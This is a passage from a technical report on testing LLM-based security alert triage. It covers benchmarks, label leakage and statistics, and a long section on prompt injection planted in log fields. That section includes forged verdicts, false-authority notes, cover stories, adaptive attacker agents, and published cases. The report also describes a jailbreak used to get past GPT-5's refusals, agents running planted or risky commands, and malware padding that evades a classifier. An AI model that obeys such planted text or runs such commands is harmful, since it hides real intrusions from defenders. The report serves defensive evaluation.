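| GUIDE | A table of evidence | One of three grades | Customers' analysts | Yes |
| ALERT-BENCH | An alert and a live SIEM | Close or escalate | A record of the attacker's actions | Yes |

None of these contains breach reports, so a regulator has to build its own test.

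Companies rarely publish their logs, so many benchmarks rely on attacks that researchers staged on simulated networks. Such traffic is often tidier than real traffic. ALERT-BENCH uses one of the eight scenarios in the public AIT log data. Three detection rules account for 96% of its harmless alerts, mostly successful mail logins and routine encrypted connections. No harmless alert in this sample came from the two web-error rules that produce most of the attack's alerts, though on a real web server, visitors who follow dead links would set off both.

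The SIABench recordings have different weaknesses. One of their two source collections keeps harmless and malicious traffic in separate files, so a model might tell them apart by address or date rather than by behaviour. The other collection dates from 2017. A SOC can largely avoid these problems by attacking a copy of its own servers, recording the results with its usual sensors, and mixing them with its own harmless alerts from the same weeks.

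### Fixing the answers

For most SOCs, the obvious source of known answers is their analysts' past decisions, but a system tested against those decisions can score well by repeating the analysts' mistakes. Suppose analysts recognised 80 of 100 attacks. A system that copies them exactly has a measured miss rate of zero and a true miss rate of 20%. A better system that catches 95% of both the recognised and the overlooked attacks finds 76 of the 80 and 19 of the 20. The test counts 4 misses and 19 false alarms, so the better system scores worse than the copy.

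The grades in GUIDE show how much analysts can disagree. Customers marked each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive", which roughly means that the alert was accurate but the activity was harmless. SOCs have no standard definition of a benign positive, and Freitas and Gharib found that 81% of their model's errors in one region involved that grade.

They also describe the more serious error, grading a real attack as harmless, as rare, at 2.4%. That figure is the 220 misgraded attacks divided by all 9,160 incidents in the test. Only 1,149 of those incidents were attacks, so the model misgraded 19% of the attacks. Some of the 220 may be cases where the analyst was wrong and the model right, since the model graded 170 of them as benign positives. But it graded the other 50 as false positives, and those alone make up 4.4% of the attacks. Testers should therefore check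 which total was used to calculate a low error rate.

*CORTEX* counts an investigation that ended with insufficient evidence as needing no action, so a system gets credit for closing such a case even though nobody knows whether the case was harmless. The paper's agents also apply listed criteria for deciding that a case needs action, such as two logins more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for someone to have traveled between them. If the analysts whose decisions became the labels followed the same criteria, the score partly measures agreement with in-house rules.

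That score is an F1 score, a common summary of the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and correctly closed cases do not affect it. On cases that needed action, CORTEX scored 0.78, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The paper lists the catch rate among its measures but leaves it out of the results table, and readers cannot work it out from F1 alone. A system could score 0.78 by missing no cases and raising many false alarms, or by raising no false alarms and missing 36% of the cases. Someone deciding whether to trust the system to close alerts would want to know how many cases it misses.

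In a staged attack, researchers know what the attacker did, so the correct answers don't depend on analysts. Tsegai and colleagues match alerts to the attacker's recorded actions and treat unmatched alerts as harmless. Still, nobody could judge some cases from the alert alone. Three of their attack alerts come from log lines that differ from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

A SOC can draw a random sample of its own closed alerts and have two analysts investigate each one independently, with as much time as they need and without seeing the original decision. A regulator can likewise fully investigate a random sample of the reports it would normally have closed. This takes a lot of work, but without it a test contains only the attacks somebody already noticed.

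### Hiding the answers, including those from the future

Labels kept in a separate file can still leak through the wording of a question or through a model's training data. Jajodia and colleagues took their deeper incidents from training websites, where a typical question asked which address had scanned the network's ports. That wording reveals that a scan took place. They changed the question to ask whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, from where. They also renamed files and reworded the descriptions, because published solutions to these exercises may have been in the models' training data.

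As a further check, the researchers tested some models on exercises published after the models' training ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly and the older GPT-4o answered 15. On a different set of seven exercises, GPT-4o answered only 25 of 68 correctly. Scores depended so much on the difficulty of the exercises that 20 questions can't establish how much a model remembered. The AIT logs have been public since 2022, so recent models tested on them may also be remembering data from training.

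A test can also leak information from after the decision. If an intruder's address was added to a public blacklist in June, a system that looks it up while being tested on April's alerts has information that no analyst had in April. Later logs are a milder case. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* lets models search logs from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after it. This is fair for a system that waits five minutes before deciding, but it gives too much information to one that decides immediately.

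A learned classifier needs the same care with its training data. Testers often shuffle all their cases and set some aside for testing. If one campaign in March raised 200 alerts, most of them will end up in the training set and the rest in the test set, so the system can grade the test alerts correctly just by recognising the campaign. In use, it will have to grade alerts from new campaigns. Freitas and Gharib describe a split that keeps the proportions of the three grades the same in the training and test sets. Such a split can still put alerts from one campaign in both sets unless the tester also separates the cases by date.

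Microsoft retrains its models every week, so a realistic test would train on all data up to one Sunday, test on the following week, then move forward a week and repeat. Training would use only the labels that existed on that Sunday, since an investigation may take a month to finish. The tester should also keep all alerts from one campaign together, in either the training data or the test data. Researchers have known about such problems for years. Tsegai and colleagues cite *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) for the point that detectors can get worse when attacks are new or harmless activity resembles an attack.

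### Letting the system search

A system that gathers its own evidence has to gather it in the test as well. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a study from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gave four language models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", together with a summary of the network logs. Half the runs used logs from an attack on a web server, and half used logs from a quiet period. None of the models called the attack malicious in any of 100 runs. When the same models could choose from a set of database queries and search other logs for keywords, they called it malicious in 93% of runs on average.

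The change from 0% to 93% overstates the benefit, because the models could also answer "uncertain". The paper's text describes the models without searches as classifying the attack as benign, but its table shows that three of the four mostly answered "uncertain". A SOC would presumably send an uncertain case to an analyst, so only "benign" answers should be counted as dismissals.

| Model | Attack closed, summary only | Attack closed, with searches | Quiet period escalated, summary only | Quiet period escalated, with searches |
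|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 86% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 37% | 15% |
| Average | 34% | 2% | 56% | 44% |

Searching still helps, most of all with Gemma, which called everything benign without it. GPT-5-mini sends every case to an analyst with or without searches, so it would save no work as a filter. With searches, though, it always called the attack "malicious" and the quiet period "uncertain", which would be valuable for ranking cases. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* concludes that the structure around a model accounts for almost all the difference between useless and accurate output, which is too strong a claim for GPT-5-mini.

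All 100 runs used the same half-hour of attack and the same quiet half-hour. They show how consistent each model is on those two cases, but provide very little evidence of its accuracy on others.

ALERT-BENCH has more cases and shows how searches go wrong. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 from an attack and 1,022 harmless. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

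- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and chooses each one after reading the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes itself checking questions, answers them and then revises its decision.

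The simplest design did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. CoVe did worst, missing 70.2% while processing more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt. A newer model might do better with every design, so these rates are less informative than the records of what the agents did.

The agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 cases without finding any records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so the empty searches were not evidence that these alerts were harmless.

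Agents also found less evidence before dismissing a case than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and three of the other four designs showed the same pattern. An analyst would want the reverse, since a dismissal may be the last time anyone looks at the alert.

Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, while CoVe mostly dismissed attacks it had already caught. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

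The five designs missed different attacks. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed only 26 of the 225 attack alerts, or 11.6%, and wrongly escalated 143 harmless ones, or 14%. It would also have had to investigate every alert five times.

### A better agent and a simpler rival

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to build another design, AIDA. A "Strategist" agent searches for evidence and commits to a verdict. An "Adversary" agent receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning, and looks for errors or gaps. A "Judge" agent decides or asks for more evidence, and its instructions require stronger grounds for closing an alert than for escalating it. In one case, the Strategist recommended escalating an alert about seven quick mail logins to one account. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed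 logins and that every connection came from the same internal address, as would happen if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, for an F1 score of 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. AIDA made more than twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, which would be roughly $1,090 a day for the SOC with 10,000 daily alerts. At that SOC's attack base rate of 0.1%, only about 8% of AIDA's escalations would be real attacks, compared with 95% in the benchmark, where attacks are much more common.

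The Strategist's own verdicts had the same 3.1% miss rate as the full design, so the debate between the agents does not explain the lower miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The other two agents therefore reduced false alarms from 43 to 12 but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. In a separate experiment on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone also caught the same share of attack alerts as the full design.

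The Strategist's instructions probably account for much of the improvement. They include warnings that an empty search does not show that an alert is harmless, and that the alert's own text may be the only sign of a scanning attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 223 came from some form of scanning. Tsegai and colleagues also adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. They rightly kept those alerts out of the test, but the comparison does not show how the five simpler designs would have done with the same advice.

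A bigger problem is that the detection rule alone identifies almost all the attack alerts. The two web-error rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that read no logs and simply escalated every alert from these two rules and closed the rest would miss 5 attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score would be 440/445, or about 0.99, which is higher than AIDA's.

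The table below compares the three methods by type of attack. It assumes that the 220 alerts from the two rules are the 220 folder-guessing and WordPress-scanning alerts, as the matching totals suggest.

| Alerts | Number | Direct-Prompt errors | AIDA errors | Two-rule errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder guessing | 126 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| WordPress scanning | 94 | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| Service scanning and privilege escalation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
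| Harmless | 1,022 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

AIDA outperformed Direct-Prompt only on alerts that could be identified from the rule's name alone. Each agent caught one of the other five. Only two alerts in the sample concern privilege escalation, the stage where an intruder gains an administrator's powers and where an analyst would most want help. Tsegai and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions from such small groups.

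The two-rule program was easy to write with the answers already known, and a proper comparison would choose the rules from earlier cases before applying them to the test. But if the 170 development alerts resembled the test sample, about 30 of them came from these two rules, and anyone who tabulated them would have noticed the pattern. The paper does not mention such a baseline in its limitations. The closest it comes to addressing this is in the study design, which excludes trained classifiers because they need labelled cases from the organisation concerned. Counting attacks by rule also needs labelled cases, but very few.

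AIDA could still be better than a list of rules. At a company whose ordinary visitors follow dead links, the two rules would raise many false alarms, and AIDA might handle those cases well. The benchmark contains no such visitors, so it does not test this. Results from a second scenario in the same collection are more encouraging. With unchanged instructions, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. The attacks included password cracking and data theft. The paper does not compare those results with a list of rules either.

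Any test of a triage system should compare it with a few baselines: closing every alert, escalating every alert, escalating by a list of rules based on earlier cases, and whatever the SOC does now. If the list of rules is as accurate as the agent, either the agent adds little or the cases are too easy. The alerts that the rules get wrong will usually show which, so a tester should report the agent's errors on those alerts separately.

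Breaking results down by type of attack guards against misleading totals. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% accuracy for a system that sorts alerts into four levels of risk, from low to critical. If fewer than 5.8% of alerts were critical, a system could reach that figure and still get every critical alert wrong.

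### How many attacks the test needs

A small test can miss a serious weakness by luck. If a system's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, a tester who sees no misses needs enough attacks to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), or roughly 3/m.

Showing a miss rate below 1% requires 299 attacks with no misses, or 473 with one. A limit of 2%, as in the example claim, requires 149 attacks with no misses, or 236 with one. The tester should set the number of attacks before starting, because anyone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result.

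The example claim sets its limit for each type of attack, so each type needs its own 149 cases, and ten types need 1,490. The public benchmarks are small by this standard. The alert part of SIABench has 55 real attacks, and even a perfect score on them would rule out only miss rates above about 5%.

Small tests also fail many good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 1% meets the 2% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 attacks without a miss. A larger test that allows a few misses is more likely to pass such a system.

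All these numbers assume that the attacks are independent, but alerts from the same campaign are related. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of cases in each group and r measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a tester has 300 attack alerts, 30 from each of ten campaigns, and r is 0.5, the correction divides 300 by 15.5. The alerts are then equivalent to about 19 independent attacks, and catching all 300 would rule out only miss rates above roughly 15%.

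AIDA's 3.1% miss rate comes from 7 misses in 225 alerts. If the alerts were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 1.5% and 6.3%. But they all belong to a single campaign, so they can't be used to estimate how much results vary between campaigns. Tsegai and colleagues reasonably chose this scenario because it had the fewest alerts of the eight and they needed to run many designs on it. The other seven would be the natural next test. Estimating the miss rate for new campaigns requires testing many campaigns and counting each one once, as a success if the system escalates any of its alerts early enough to matter.

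Running the same case again does not add to the number of cases tested, but it is still worth doing because a language model can give different answers to the same case. Jajodia and colleagues ran two models three times each with settings meant to remove randomness, and the results still varied, especially GPT-4o's on the harder tasks. If a system dismisses a real attack in one run out of three, the tester should count a third of a miss, since a live system normally gets only one run.

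### Counting refusals, timeouts and failed searches

Some investigations end without a verdict, and testers are often tempted to leave them out. During the SIABench tests, GPT-5 stopped with policy-violation errors, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, to let it complete every scenario. That was reasonable for measuring the model's capability, but the published scores are for GPT-5 with a jailbreak. A SOC that uses the model without one should expect some cases to fail.

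GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions about incidents. The smallest Llama model ran out of turns on 63%, often because it kept repeating the same command. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best performer, still ran out of turns on 5%. Long logs also caused GPT-4o to exceed the amount of text it could handle in 11 of the 25 incidents when it had no component to summarise the output of its tools.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* leaves out its results on malware reports because the reports ran to as many as 128,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), and its models were trained on texts of at most 8,000 tokens. Readers of the paper can allow for that omission, but a SOC still has to handle the long reports it receives.

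The tester should find out what the live system does when the model fails, and score those cases accordingly. Suppose a system faces 1,000 attacks, catches 940, closes 20 and fails on 40. If the tester drops the failures, the miss rate is 20 in 960, or 2.1%. If the live system closes a case when the model fails, the true miss rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If it escalates failed cases, the miss rate is 2%, but analysts have more work. At 10,000 alerts a day, a 4% failure rate would send them 400 extra cases. At ten minutes each, those cases would take 67 of the 100 hours allowed in the example claim. If failed cases wait in a queue, each attack that nobody reads in time is a miss.

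Failures may also be more common among attacks than among harmless alerts. Attack logs contain hostile commands and malicious code, which are more likely to trigger a model's safety rules, and a busy intruder leaves long logs. The tester should therefore report the failure rate separately for each group.

An investigation can appear to finish normally even when one of its searches failed. If the SIEM rejects a badly written query, the agent may assume the search found nothing and close the alert. ALERT-BENCH records rejected queries separately from successful searches that found no records. A tester who does the same can check each dismissal for searches that never ran. If the dismissed alert was a real attack, the tester should still count a miss, because the agent closed the alert whatever the cause. The tester should also record the failed search so that someone can fix it.

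## Testing with misleading text planted in logs and breach reports

A system can do well on every case with a known answer and still dismiss a real attack because the attacker's request contained a sentence calling it routine maintenance. The next test puts misleading text wherever an attacker could put it and measures how many decisions change. Some planted text tells the model what to do, but the text that works best on current models often makes a false claim instead.

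### How a visitor's words reach the model

In the running example, the server copies the visitor's user agent into its log, and the SIEM stores it. When an alert fires, software pastes the log line into the model's input, or an agent finds it with a search. The developer's instructions, the alert and the visitor's words are now all in one text, and the model has no separate record of who wrote which part. Developers can put tags around the visitor's words, but the tags are also text, so a visitor can imitate them.

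Planting text this way takes the attacker almost no effort. In other settings, an attacker has to get the victim to open a web page or document that contains the text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a SOC records hostile requests by design, so a single request can carry both the attack and text that explains it away. The paper's list of fields that attackers write also includes attempted usernames, the names that machines look up on the internet, and the body of a request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of files in cloud storage. It also warns that decoys, the fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, make the problem worse, because an intruder who can write to a decoy can put any text there and expect a defender's system to read it.

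Some planted text never reaches the model, because a server may cut off a long field or a SIEM may discard it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour first traces which fields make it into a working SIEM and then tests whether text in each one can steer an agent. This is the right order, because a correct verdict does not show that the model resisted the planted text if that text never reached it.

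Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on a real product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Tenable, a security company, put text in the user agent of a request to a test victim's cloud service. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the summary included Tenable's planted phishing link. The screen hid the full entry unless the user expanded it. The attack needed no login, so an attacker could have sent the same text to every public service on Google's cloud. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it, by no longer making links in log summaries clickable. That fix blocks one harmful result but doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model, so it would not protect a triage verdict.

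The second case concerns OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to its users' email and machines. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) reports that OpenClaw copied parts of incoming requests into its logs without cleaning them, so an attacker could plant nearly 15 kilobytes of text, or several pages. According to *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026), OpenClaw's reply was that the impact is limited for anyone who doesn't feed logs to a language model, but a SOC with an LLM triage system does feed logs to one. Both cases are demonstrations by researchers and don't show that criminals have used the method.

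### Four kinds of text against one small model

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text works. They generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, and gave them to gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The malicious entries covered six kinds of attack, including database attacks, password attacks and scanning. Into one attacker-written field of each malicious entry, the researchers inserted one of four kinds of text:

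- a direct command to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that seems to come from the SOC's own staff
- an imitation of trusted formatting, such as a forged end to the log followed by a forged verdict
- a command made to look like encoded data

The model either labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response. It worked under four levels of defence. The first had no protection. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags, dropped the filter and restricted the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, meaning that the model labelled a malicious entry benign, wrote a summary that hid or played down the attack, or advised against acting. It leaves out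 the fake encoded text, which never succeeded.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
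| Summary | Imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advice | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice | Imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all 12 combinations | | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct commands never got a malicious entry labelled benign, probably because developers train models to resist such well-known phrases. A tester who tried only direct commands would have concluded that the system was safe. With no defence in place, a false claim of authority got 68% of malicious entries labelled benign, even though each entry also contained the evidence of the attack.

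Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. Imitated formatting corrupted 96% of them. The model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Almost none of the corrupted summaries contained an explicit "benign" verdict, so a monitor that searched for that word would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The fall in the average from 26.6% to 11.8% makes the defences look better than they are, because it includes kinds of text that rarely work and that attackers would have little reason to use. With fixed outputs, the most effective text still succeeded 33% of the time on labels, 38% on summaries and 20% on advice. Fixed outputs had the lowest average but were not the best defence for every task. On labels, false authority succeeded 33% of the time against fixed outputs, compared with 22% against the filter and 15% against tags alone. With 120 entries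 per condition, the gap between fixed outputs and the filter could be chance, but the gap between fixed outputs and tags alone is too large for that. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the output doesn't stop the model from reading the false claim, and that having few answers to choose from pushes more decisions towards "benign". They did not test this explanation or try combining the filter with fixed outputs.

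They also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicted each result from earlier research without calling the model. It predicted that direct commands would succeed on 92% of undefended labels, but the actual figure was zero. Across the conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for advice. The simulation failed because models had changed since the earlier research. For the same reason, the percentages in the table are not a reliable guide to how a newer model will behave.

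The experiment has other limits. The logs were synthetic, nobody revised a planted text after it failed, and the model had no tools to look for more evidence. Pandey and Bhujang included the 80 harmless entries to expose any defence that calls everything malicious, but they report no error rates for those entries, so a SOC could not tell how many extra false alarms each defence would cause.

### From one log entry to a whole attack

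What a success rate means in practice depends on how many successes the attacker needs. If each try succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

chance of succeeding all k times = sᵏ

At the average success rate of 11.8%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation applies when the attacker needs to get past the system only once and loses little by failing, such as when sending the same attack to ten companies. If an intrusion leaves five log entries that the system judges separately, and an analyst who sees any one of them would uncover the rest, the attacker must hide all five. With a 68% chance of hiding each entry, the chance of hiding all five is only about 15%.

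Both calculations assume that outcomes are independent, but a model often gives the same answer when it reads the same text twice. If all outcomes were identical, ten tries would be no better than one, so the chance would stay at 11.8%, while the chance of hiding all five entries would rise from 15% to 68%. An attacker who varies the text benefits more from repeated tries. Using the average also understates the risk from some attacks. At the 33% rate for false authority against fixed outputs, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

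If an agent reads all five entries together, a planted sentence in one may change how the model reads the others, so neither formula applies and a tester has to replay the whole attack.

### Newer models and attackers who revise

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested two newer models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, on alerts from a simulated company. Canale instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed texts containing commands to the model changed one of flash-lite's verdicts and none of Gemini 4's, a result similar to that of the older experiment.

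Canale then had another language model play the attacker. It wrote text for the fields an intruder could control, saw only whether the alert was closed, and tried again if it wasn't. Without any planted text, flash-lite had closed the alerts for 19 of the 46 attacks. The attacker got 22% of the other 27 closed on the first try and 56% within eight tries, so flash-lite missed about 34 of the 46 attacks (74%) in all. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 without planted text. The attacker got 17% of the rest closed on the first try and no more in the next three, for a total of about 8 of 28 missed (29%). Even Gemini 4's miss rate is far above any limit a SOC would accept.

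The planted texts that misled the AI were cover stories that described the intruder's activity as an approved repair, a routine health check or work under a support ticket. Instructing the AI to treat fields as data, not commands, doesn't help much against these, because a cover story misleads it with false data. Human analysts face the same difficulty, but they can call the team that supposedly approved the work.

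*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, found the same weakness in agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. An outsider with no special access to the system or knowledge of it could plant false explanations of errors in its logs and lead an agent to choose a harmful repair. The repair looked like a good way to complete the agent's task, so the planted text didn't have to override that task. The text also got past two prompt-injection filters, from Microsoft and Meta.

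Spotting planted text doesn't guarantee a safe decision. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands, along with tools for investigating and fixing problems. The models ran the planted command word for word in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. Sonnet flagged the text as suspicious in 115 of 160 trials, but ran a different risky command in 31. It ran no such commands in 50 trials on logs without planted text, so the text probably influenced it. Trials without planted text are needed for comparison because a model may run risky commands anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 9 of 50 such trials. With planted text, Opus ran a risky command in 25 of 160 trials. In 14 of those it ran the planted command, but the planted text may have had nothing to do with the other 11.

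The attacker's persistence and skill both make a large difference. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents write planted text for 100 everyday tasks that involved tools. The text had to make the model call a particular tool unrelated to the task. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model resisted every attempt.

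| Defending model | Strong attacker, 150 tries | Strong attacker, 320 tries | Weaker attacker, 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The strong attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself, and the weaker one was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon had a perfect score against Flash, so a tester who used only Flash would have found no weakness in Argon. The last three models have openly available weights, which may attract SOCs that don't want to send their logs to an outside company. This evidence suggests that these three models need the most protection.

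These percentages are not miss rates for triage. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences and showed the attacking agents how close each attempt came, which helps the attacker. But getting a model to call an exact tool with exact values is probably harder than persuading it that an alert is harmless. When the weaker attacker could also read the model's reasoning, Argon's score fell from 100% to 92%, so a product that shows its reasoning to customers may help an attacker who buys a copy.

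Smaller models show a similar gap between fixed and revised attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for defences of a small Qwen model. On average across these defences, the most successful fixed attack on each worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful revised attack worked 41.8% of the time.

### Which defences hold

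Separating data from instructions takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a weak defence on its own. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, tags cut the success rate of false claims of authority against labels from 68% to 15%, but three-quarters of summaries remained vulnerable to imitated formatting. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two methods of this kind, one that marks trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attackers who kept revising their attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

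Filters that look for planted text have a similar problem. Shah tested commercial and open-source filters on 32 planted commands. Microsoft's filter and the open-source filter each caught one, Google's caught none, and Amazon's did not inspect material that an agent had retrieved. The filters recognised the same commands outside a log, so the surrounding timestamps and error messages had disguised them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a tool that cleans incoming text withstood standard and reworded attacks. It failed noticeably only when an attacker revised the text over ten rounds to defeat that particular tool.

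Removing the visitor's words altogether is a stronger measure. Pasquini and colleagues report that their tool for doing this blocked their attacks without making fault diagnosis worse, because an agent can usually diagnose a fault without knowing what a visitor typed. An agent in a SOC is more likely to need that text, since the requested path may be the only sign of an attack. The SOC could have ordinary code describe such a field, for example by giving its length and whether it contains database commands, and pass only the description to the model. The model would lose some detail, and attackers could try to fool the code that writes the description.

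Labeling each field with who wrote it helps most against cover stories when the system uses the label to check the claim. For example, if a user agent field mentions approved maintenance, the system can look for that maintenance in the company's own change records, which an outsider can't edit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI in network and IT operations, likewise recommends checking manipulated signals against independent measurements. The check fails if the intruder can also alter the records, so that case needs a separate test.

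Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. This is useful only if software checks what kind of field the model cites. In Canale's tests, the models never cited an event that did not exist, and when the case was a real attack, more than half of the events they cited were part of the attack. They still closed many of the alerts for those attacks. Checking that the cited events exist would have caught none of these mistakes. A rule that rejects a benign verdict if it rests only on attacker-written fields could catch some of them, but nobody in these studies tested one.

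Better evidence supports limiting what the model may decide. Canale's full system calculates a risk score with ordinary code and sends the highest-risk alerts to analysts without using the model. The model can close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25. The limits on closing alerts kept it from hiding four attacks but added 2.5 false alarms a day.

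When Canale tested the revising attacker against this system, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it tried. Twice it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't write into. The result is encouraging, but with only seven attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 35%. In three further simulated periods, Gemini 4 hid four attacks with no attacker trying to influence it.

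The confidence requirement is the weakest part of this design, because the model writes its own confidence score. Small models that Canale trained for the task gave every answer a score of 90%, so the requirement never stopped them. Limits are more reliable when they depend on facts the model can't change, such as the importance of the server or the number of separate detectors that fired.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports controls outside the model. Its attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models behind nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply for the secrets before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attempts. Such a check is possible because the secrets are known in advance. A SOC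 can use code to enforce who may close which alerts, but code can't detect every false verdict, because a wrong "benign" looks exactly like a right one.

### Altering an attack to fool a classifier

An attacker who alters an input to evade a conventional classifier still needs the attack to work. For example, the attacker can write anything in a web request's user-agent field, but the requested path still has to reach the vulnerable plugin. Spreading requests over a week to avoid a spike in traffic also means the attack takes a week.

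Canale tried published evasion methods on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program file and estimates whether it is malicious. One method pads the file with bytes the program never uses, so it still runs as before. Random padding, or padding copied from harmless files, fooled MalConv at most 1% of the time. An attacker with full access to MalConv could calculate more effective padding. Adding 1 kilobyte of it fooled MalConv on 2.6% of files, and adding 10 kilobytes fooled it on 16.8%. A test therefore has to state how many bytes the attacker may add.

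These deliberate changes reduced accuracy less than an ordinary difference between files did. MalConv flagged 0.09% of harmless programs made with familiar software-building tools, but 29.9% of those made with an unfamiliar set. A different classifier in the same study caught 97% to 99% of malware from families in its training data, but 70% to 96% of malware from new families. An attacker may evade detection more easily by writing a new program than by disguising an old one, so a test should include both.

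Testers can check whether an altered file still works by running it on an isolated machine, and whether an altered request still works by sending it to a copy of the server. Allowing only tiny alterations makes a classifier look stronger than it is, so testers should allow changes to everything except what the attacker needs to keep.

### A test plan

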